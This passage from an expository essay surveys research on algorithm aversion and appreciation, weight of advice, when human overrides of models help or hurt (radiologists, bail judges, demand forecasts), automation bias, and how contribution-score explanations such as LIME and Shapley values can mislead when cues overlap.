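| *True figure, from the average pay* | | | *18%* | *14%* |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. People who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it about half a point lower than people who had not. Confidence in themselves hardly differed between the two groups, although their own errors were larger than the model's.

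People's estimates of the model's accuracy complicate this account. Every group overestimated it, but the people who had seen the model's predictions came closest to the truth, so they had learned something correct about the model. Those who had seen both forecasters thought, on average, that the model would be within 5 percentiles more often than they would, yet most of them bet on themselves. Across all five of the team's experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, and most people used the model only when it seemed clearly better.

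In two of the other experiments, people predicted how US states ranked for departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Seeing its predictions still made people less likely to choose it. In the larger of these experiments, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had seen its predictions expected about 15. People who expect so much accuracy will probably be disappointed even by a good model.

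### Letting people change the forecast

Telling people in advance how large a model's errors usually are may not be enough to make them use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 people that a model's predictions of school pupils' percentiles on a maths test were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use all 20 of the model's forecasts unchanged or none at all, only 32 percent chose the model.

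The share rose to 76 percent among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent among people who could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts. Most did not use all of this freedom. Those who could adjust every forecast moved it by 4.7 percentiles on average. People in the group without this option worked without seeing the model's figures, and their forecasts were 18.7 percentiles away from the model's. The option to adjust therefore kept people much closer to the model, and they earned more as a result.

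In a later experiment, how much people were allowed to change the model's forecasts did not affect how many of them used it. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and did not lose confidence in the model after it made mistakes. These results suggest that people object both to a model's errors and to being unable to change a forecast they think is wrong. Intolerance of error, which Einhorn and others had blamed for people's rejection of models, would not explain why allowing a small adjustment helps so much.

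The remedy makes people more willing to use the model, and it would presumably do the same if the model were bad. Whether people's changes improve the forecasts is a separate question.

### Weight of advice

Few jobs require people to choose once between a model and themselves. More often, someone forms an estimate, sees the model's figure and moves some of the way towards it. Psychologists measure how far she moves with the weight of advice:

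weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 140 pounds. She then receives advice that he weighs 163 pounds, and settles on 150. Her weight of advice is (150 − 140) ÷ (163 − 140) = 10 ÷ 23, or about 0.43. It would be 0 if she had kept her first answer and 1 if she had adopted the advice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the man's true weight. The researchers told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and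 0.30 among those told it came from other people.

Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected the opposite.

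A weight of 0.45 is still low for this advice. Someone who receives an estimate from one equally accurate person should usually average it with her own, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically give such advice only 0.30 to 0.35. If the advice is the average of n people who are as accurate as she is, and whose errors are independent, her own estimate is one of n + 1, so she should give the advice a weight of n ÷ (n + 1). That is 0.9 for nine people and almost 1 for 415. In practice the right weight would be lower, because people tend to misjudge a photograph in the same direction and the participants did not know how many estimates the average contained. But the advice was almost exactly right, so both groups would have done better to follow it more closely. The algorithm label therefore reduced their under-reliance without causing over-reliance.

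The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who moves from 162 to 163 has a weight of 1, the same as someone who moves from 100 to 163. The measure also does not show whether the person was right to move. If a doctor gives a model's estimate no weight because she knows that a test result in the file belongs to another patient, she has used the model well.

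### Oneself, a stranger and an algorithm

The findings on algorithm aversion and appreciation conflict less than they seem to, because the same opinion of algorithms can produce both. Suppose someone trusts her own judgement most, an algorithm's next and a stranger's least. If she has to choose between her own judgement and the algorithm's, she chooses her own and looks averse to algorithms. If she receives advice from either the algorithm or the stranger, she adjusts her estimate more when the advice comes from the algorithm, and so looks appreciative of algorithms.

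Some evidence suggests that many people are like her. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate instead of someone else's. In the 2015 experiments, more people chose the model over another participant than over themselves, although these results come from separate experiments. Logg and colleagues also complain that later writers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, even though its control groups mostly preferred the model.

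However, self-regard can't be the whole explanation. When Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and a stranger, those who had seen the model's predictions were still less likely to choose it. The people in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so visible errors probably explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

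People don't always reject a model after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues mention work by Jaap Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer system, even after seeing the system make mistakes. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people's aversion to the AI disappeared as the error researchers reported for it became smaller.

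### Why a worse forecaster can be more attractive

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) offers another reason for preferring human judgement. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, a forecast that misses by 10 points seems much worse than a perfect one, but missing by 40 seems only a little worse than missing by 30.

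Suppose a person's displeasure is the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 9 points causes a displeasure of 3. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 points the other half, which causes a displeasure of 0 or 5, averaging 2.5. The person prefers the human, even though the human's average error is 12.5 points, compared with the model's 9.

This preference leads people to favour human judgement most when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best algorithm will then rarely be almost exactly right. The preference is sensible if only a near-perfect forecast is worth anything, as in a contest to guess the number of sweets in a jar, but it is dangerous when choosing a drug dose, because one very large error can do more harm than many small ones.

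People may also compare the model with a target when they should compare it with the alternative. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which people who had heard that an algorithm did not usually meet their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

### Experts and the effort of taking advice

Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition suggest that an expert's resistance is reasonable only if she has had regular cues and useful feedback. Many forecasters of world events have had little of either.

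Experts may also accept less advice over time without having seen it fail. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The advice was always appropriate, and the researchers never told people whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance still accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on.

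Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing a recommendation with one's own opinion. In a second version, the researchers told people that the AI would advise selectively, and it gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions. The decline among self-described experts was smaller in this version. People who did not think of themselves as experts tended to accept less advice, perhaps because they had wanted help with every decision. The researchers did not assign expertise at random, so self-described experts may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their use of advice.

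A hospital might therefore misread why its radiologists ignore a model. The radiologists may have noticed the model's errors, but they may also be tired of considering its output on every scan. Publishing the model's accuracy would do little to reduce that tiredness.

### Dislike, distrust and mistaken rejection

A patient may believe a program diagnoses better than her doctor and still want the doctor to make the decision. Another patient may have no objection to programs but think this one is inaccurate. People often use the term "algorithm aversion" for both reactions, and also for the quite different claim that someone who rejected a model would have been better off following it.

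In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue that preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's looks like a serious mistake if the algorithm generally performs better, but seems right if people do. If nobody knows which performs better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. The causes they list include a wish to stay in control and moral discomfort, neither of which a more accurate model would address, and a belief that some experts know things an algorithm does not.

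Different measures support different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike having an algorithm do the task. | They prefer a human even when they believe both are equally accurate. | Whether they would refuse to use the algorithm |
| People distrust the algorithm. | They report low confidence in it or expect large errors. | Whether their expectations are wrong |
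| People rely on it less than on a human. | They choose it less often with money at stake, or give the same advice less weight. | Whether relying on it more would have helped |
| People reject it by mistake. | They reject it, and records show that following it would have served their goals better. | Whether dislike, distrust or something else was the cause |

The 2015 experiments are unusual because they include almost all of this evidence. They show that many people gave up money by rejecting the model. However, the average loss in the admissions experiment was 40 cents, which someone who enjoys relying on her own judgement might accept. A survey in which people say they would rather have a human doctor supports only a claim about dislike or distrust, depending on what respondents are told about accuracy.

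People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they do. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites a study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Schaap and colleagues also ran three experiments with 841 people, varying how much control people kept over a financial or romantic decision and how good the outcome would be. They found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. People weighed control against better outcomes, and the balance differed between financial and romantic decisions.

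### Averages over many studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating each person as an individual.

The results fitted this proposal. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in settings that met both conditions, and preferred humans by 0.50 in all other settings. The preference for AI is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human about 58 percent of the time.

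Results vary a great deal around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis after splitting the settings at the median for capability and for personalization. It also gives the range in which the effect in a new study should fall 80 percent of the time. Positive numbers are results in favour of AI.

| AI seems capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average preference | Range for a new study |
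|---|---|---|---|
| More | Less | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| More | More | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Less | More | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Less | Less | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

Every range includes zero, so a company could not use this table to predict whether its customers will accept a particular system. The need for personal treatment also seems to count against AI only when people think it is capable. When they think it is less capable, the average is lower in settings that need less personal treatment, although the difference may be due to chance.

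Preferring the adviser you believe is more capable is not a bias. If that belief explains much of the aversion in these studies, the important question is whether it is correct, and we can't answer it by averaging preferences. The pooled studies also measured very different things, from trust in self-driving cars to the credibility of news stories written by software.

Efendić and colleagues reported in 2020 that slow responses reduce people's trust in algorithmic predictions but not in human ones. People may take a human's delay as a sign of careful thought and a computer's as a sign of difficulty. A delay caused by a busy server is unrelated to the quality of the forecast, so it is no reason to trust the model less. The effect may have changed since 2020, because many people now use chatbots that take longer when they work through a problem before answering.

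*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small overall reluctance to accept AI, which has been decreasing. Its measure of acceptance combines attitudes with decisions to use a system, so the reluctance could come from people who think badly of AI or from people who think well of it but don't use it.

Attempts to reduce aversion to algorithms have had modest success. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the circumstances in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55 standard deviations. They think the most promising methods include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither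 method gives people information about whether the algorithm is right in their case, and both could increase over-reliance on a poor algorithm. Trials of these methods should include some bad advice to test whether people still reject it.

### Judging advice and acting on it

People seem to judge AI advice more favourably when they do not have to decide whether to accept it. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates studies in which people evaluated advice as bystanders from studies in which they decided whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for human or AI advice. Those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, though less strongly when the decision had little to do with them personally.

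Qin and colleagues found a similar difference, with appreciation of AI stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A bystander who praises an AI's health plan risks nothing if it is bad, but a patient who follows it may become ill. A company that tests its AI adviser by asking people to rate sample answers may therefore overestimate how many will act on them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and behaviour in the same experiment. People entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

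People rated the chatbot about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation higher than the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice. But there were no statistically significant differences in average donations, which were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

The experiment leaves open whether advice had an effect. Maier and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here measure how much more likely the data are if there is no difference between two groups than if there is some difference. The factor was 5.2 for the chatbot against the human adviser, but only 2.4 for the chatbot against no advice. A factor of 2.4 would raise the probability of no difference from 50 percent to about 70 percent. The reported figures are compatible with the chatbot having lowered the average donation by up to £10 or raised it by up to £1.

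It also does not show that people distrusted the chatbot with real money. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot recommended £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who followed either adviser would have donated about the same. The chatbot also affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When an adviser recommends exactly what a person already intends, the weight of advice is undefined, because following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same donation. To learn whether the higher ratings make people more willing to follow a chatbot, researchers would need the chatbot and the human advisers to make the same recommendation, one that people had not already chosen.

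## Correcting a model with one's own knowledge

Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Suppose it gives a probability of 90 percent, and then someone learns that the professor broke his leg that morning. The formula does not account for broken legs because they rarely appear in past data. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 percent and predict that he will stay at home.

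A broken leg is a plain fact that nearly settles the question, and the formula has not counted it. Few reasons people give for overriding a model are like this. If a member of the admissions committee thinks an applicant seemed unmotivated at interview, she has only an impression, and interviews predict poorly. If she objects to the applicant's low grades, she is using information the formula already includes.

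### Why people find too many broken legs

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 cases, the model is wrong because of a real "broken leg", a decisive fact it doesn't take into account. In the other 980, it is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who overrides the model in exactly those 20 cases turns 20 wrong answers into right ones. But if she also overrides it in 50 ordinary cases, because of details that seem decisive but are irrelevant, she makes 40 right answers wrong and corrects 10 wrong ones. Overall, she ends up with 10 fewer right answers than the model alone. At this rate, about 33 overrides in ordinary cases are enough to cancel the gain from the 20 justified ones.

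Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Almost every file contains something unusual, and it is easy to think of a reason why it might matter. People may also never learn that an override was wrong. For example, a committee that rejects an applicant the formula favoured will not find out how she would have done.

### How much weight the model deserves

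Most disagreements with a model are less clear-cut than the broken-leg case, and the sensible response is often to compromise. Suppose a model and a person both estimate a quantity, such as next month's sales, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Let m be the standard error of the model's estimate (the typical size of its mistakes), h the standard error of the person's, and r the correlation between their errors. These errors are usually correlated if the two rely on the same evidence.

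If the model gets weight w and the person gets 1 − w, the squared standard error of the combined estimate is

w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2wm² − 2(1 − w)h² + 2(1 − 2w)rhm = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the model:

w = (h² − rhm) ÷ (h² + m² − 2rhm)

The table shows the results for a model with a standard error of 10 and a person with a standard error of 15. The last column uses a weight of 0.45, the average that people gave to an algorithm's advice in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment.

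| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Standard error with the best weight | Standard error with a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 9.8 | 12.2 |

If their errors are unrelated, the person can improve on the model's standard error of 10 even though she is much less accurate than the model. Her estimate adds nothing when the correlation between their errors, r, equals the model's standard error divided by hers (m ÷ h), which is 2/3 here.

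Above that point the best weight on the model is greater than 1, so the best estimate moves away from the person's. If the model predicts 100 and the person predicts 110, the best estimate at a correlation of 0.8 is about 97.6. She tends to make the same mistakes as the model, only larger, so an estimate from her that is higher than the model's is a sign that the model's is slightly too high.

Someone who gives this model a weight of 0.45 does better than the model alone only if the correlation is below about 0.16, which is a hard condition to meet when two forecasters have read the same file. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the person receiving the advice. In their theory, the effect of an AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

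The formula is hard to use in practice because people rarely know h or r unless they have kept records of their own estimates. It also gives the best single weight for a whole class of cases, which can be wrong for a particular case. For example, someone who has heard about a broken leg should give the model almost no weight that evening and go back to trusting it the next day.

### One weight for every case

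People seem to find it difficult to adjust how much they rely on an algorithm according to what they know. In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

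Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and a shop manager always averages its forecast with her own guess. In an ordinary week she has no extra information but guesses 120, so she forecasts 110 and probably makes the prediction worse. In another week she knows that a promotion will add 40 units, so she has good reason to forecast 140, but she averages again and forecasts 120. The same habit makes her rely on the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second.

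*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it has not used, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The manager would answer "nothing" in the ordinary week and "add 40" in the week of the promotion. A complete forecast would also include her guess about normal demand, which the algorithm can estimate better. The paper proves, for simplified models of a forecaster who makes random errors, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions.

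Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to stop averaging their own predictions with an algorithm's and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked. This reduced prediction error by 34 percent. Showing people which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25 percent. People can't tell which of their own facts are new unless they know which ones the algorithm has already used.

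### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Radiologists often know things that a model does not. A shadow on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is more likely, and if not, cancer becomes more likely. An AI that sees only the image can't take the cough into account.

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities for various conditions, or both. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays under all four arrangements, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.

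Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the X-ray and the patient's history. This is a reasonable standard, but the experts' average opinion can still be wrong.

The AI alone came closer to the standard than 78 percent of the radiologists did. The extra information in the clinical history reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the standard by 4 percent. The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

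A radiologist who used the AI's predictions correctly could never expect to do worse with them than without them, since she could always ignore them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence, and found two.

One error was giving the AI too little weight. If the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment were independent, she should multiply her own odds by the prediction's likelihood ratio. The radiologists acted as if they had first raised that ratio to the power 0.26 and their own odds to the power 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 9 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8.

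They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This resembles the neglect of overlap that Enke and Zimmermann found, and it can lead people to revise their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60 percent, while the AI's estimate is 30 percent. Because 30 percent is above the usual 10, it looks like further evidence of illness, and with the weights above she would raise her estimate to about 67 percent. But if the AI based its estimate on the same shadow, she has already counted that evidence, and the AI's lower figure is a reason to lower her estimate.

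In 22.5 percent of the readings that the researchers analysed for this mistake, ignoring the overlap moved the radiologist's judgement in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction made the reading less accurate. Giving the AI too little weight would not have done this by itself, because someone who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, and her decisions can only improve. Urging radiologists to trust an AI more may therefore be risky unless they are also taught about the overlap.

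Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists behave in practice. For shadows on the lung, the best policy usually gave the case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's prediction. If missing the condition cost less than $100, the AI would decide nearly every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction also made radiologists about 4 percent slower.

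These results come from one image-reading model, first published in 2019, and radiologists who had seen 50 examples of its output. Longer experience or better training might change the results. But a study of fact-checking by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overrated their own information and partly because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the remaining cases added almost nothing.

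### Judges and bail

American bail judges decide whether a defendant should go free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and previous convictions, and recommends release or detention. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason.

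Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same way as the algorithm but releases more of them than it recommends would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test.

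Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which let the researchers see how such defendants behave when free. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all such defendants.

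On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The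 better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges had few opportunities to find a broken leg. They generally made their decision from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts the algorithm had not used, such as signs of mental illness, and the best judges seem to have made good use of them. A judge with more time to question defendants might find more useful facts, but would also hear more irrelevant details.

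The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent reliably, even though the average judge had about 610 cases and 110 overrides. This makes it hard to limit overrides to those judges.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Guidelines are not statistical models, but deciding when to depart from them requires the same kind of judgement.

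### Automation bias

The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when there is good evidence against it. A person may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the system did not raise an alarm.

In a flight-simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, pilots received a false alert of an engine fire, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who got the alert shut down the engine, even though they had said in interviews that they would not do so because of such an alert alone.

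The radiologists and the pilots may have made different mistakes because they were doing different jobs. The radiologists examined each X-ray and formed their own opinion. The pilots were monitoring a system that usually works, and an engine fire calls for quick action. Someone who checks a system that is right 99 percent of the time will rarely find an error, and may well check less carefully after a few months. Improving a model's accuracy can therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain.

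The usual explanations for why people follow a model's wrong judgement are that they trust it more than their own or want to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people also feel social pressure to agree with an algorithm, because their workplace or society treats it as legitimate. They tested this in four studies modelled on conformity experiments, in which people often go along with a group that is plainly wrong. If they are right, telling an employee that a model sometimes fails will not be enough to make her correct it, because she may already know it is wrong and still think she is supposed to follow it.

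Following a recommendation can also protect the person who makes the decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who released him on her own initiative will attract more criticism than one who followed an official recommendation. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), summarizing this work in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. The judges had not learned anything new about the defendants, so a change in incentives is a plausible explanation.

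Public pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before standing for re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Frequent agreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that people have checked its recommendations and found them sound.

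### How people and models perform together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Whether combining a person with a model helps depends on the comparison. Knowable Magazine reports an analysis of 43 clinical trials which found that doctors detect more polyps in colonoscopies when an AI assists them. The comparison was with doctors working without AI, since the software cannot perform the examination alone. The result is good evidence for giving doctors the tool, but it does not show that doctors improve on the AI's judgement. The task also suits collaboration because a doctor can look directly at a spot the software has flagged,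 while a radiologist shown a figure such as "30 percent" has nothing comparable to look at.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising wrong advice. This is a problem for the common plan of having a person supervise a model once it has become more accurate than people. Results also varied by type of task, with combinations losing accuracy on decisions but showing signs of gains when creating something, such as a text.

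Their experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they cannot establish how people work with newer systems. The more recent studies of radiologists, fact-checkers and product forecasts mostly help explain why combining people's judgements with a model's gives disappointing results. People have useful information, but they overrate it, count evidence the model has already used a second time, or give their own judgement the same weight in cases where they have no special knowledge.

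People are most likely to improve a model's forecasts if they override them only when they have a relevant fact that they know the model lacks. They usually make a forecast worse when they override it because of a general impression or a cue the model has already used. People can't always tell which kind of override they are making, so an office that allows overrides should record each one, with its reason, before the outcome is known.

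Overriding a model's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy, on average, only if the model would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If someone's overrides are right 60 percent of the time, it takes about 100 overrides with known outcomes before the difference from 50 percent is twice its standard error. A person who overrides 5 percent of cases needs 2,000 cases to make 100 overrides. Pooling the records of a whole office would be quicker, and sorting them by reason could show that overrides help when they are based on a fact the model lacked, such as a broken leg, but not when they are based on a poor impression at interview.

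## What explanations and simpler models let people see

A person who wants to override a model only when she knows a fact it lacks must first know which facts it used. Designers can show her the model's formula, a score for each cue's contribution, similar past cases, or the model's confidence level. Any of these can make a judgement feel less mysterious, but experiments have found that people who understand a model better do not always use it better.

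### What a person can see

The admissions formula, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, gave Applicant A a score of 0.60. Anyone who has the formula can repeat the calculation, try other values, and see that the interview played no part. But they cannot tell from the formula how accurate the model is, or why grades should count for less than test scores. A larger formula would also become unreadable long before it was the size of a neural network.

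A contribution score describes one case. Applicant A gets +0.50 from her GRE, −0.20 from her grades and +0.30 from her college, for a total of 0.60. These scores are exact for a weighted sum. In a neural network, the effect of one cue depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide the result. A popular method called LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a small weighted sum to the outputs. Its scores describe that sum, which resembles the model only for cases close to this one. Other methods use Lloyd Shapley's 1953 idea for dividing a gain among the players of a game. They add the cues one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over every possible order. All these methods raise the question of faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what produced the answer.

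An office could instead show the five past applicants most like A and how they did. The reader gets a rough success rate and may notice a difference between A and the others that the model did not take into account. But she does not learn which similarities affected the model's judgement, and a different measure of similarity would select different applicants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) notes that one example can contain much more information than one cue, and asks whether people can handle as many examples as cues.

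A calibrated model's confidence score shows how often judgements made with that confidence are right, but not the reasons for them. The score may also be badly wrong for a case unlike any in the training data.

The US standards institute, NIST (2021), distinguishes interpreting an output from explaining the mechanism that produced it. Interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and the user's goals. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may only need to interpret a risk score, while an engineer repairing the model needs to know the mechanism.

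### Contribution scores when cues overlap

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's debts and her income, and records the income twice, once from the application form and once from a payslip. The two figures always agree. One applicant's income and debts are both one standard deviation above average. Here are three possible sets of weights, which are also her contribution scores:

| Income on the form | Income on the payslip | Debts | Total score |
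|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| +5.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The three models give every applicant the same score as long as the two income figures match, so no test on past cases could distinguish them. Someone who reads the middle row may conclude that debts mattered most, although income as a whole contributed 2.0. The applicant might think from the bottom row that the income on her payslip had counted against her.

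Shapley's method still leaves the analyst to choose how to divide credit between the form and the payslip. The model in the top row ignores the payslip. If the analyst adds the form first, it contributes 2.0 and the payslip adds nothing. If she adds the payslip first, she has to decide what it is worth on its own. She can score it 0, because the program never uses it, and the final scores are then 2.0 for the form and 0 for the payslip. Or she can reason that a high income on the payslip implies a high income on the form, so the payslip is worth 2.0 and the form adds nothing. Averaging the two orders then gives 1.0 each. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether they describe the program or the information in the cues. If the analyst treats the two incomes as one cue, it scores 2.0 in all three models.

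A model's inputs usually overlap only partly in practice, but even partial overlap can produce odd weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues used a model of New York apartment prices that gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms. They suspect that some people took the negative weight for a mistake and trusted the model less.

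### Predicting, noticing and deciding

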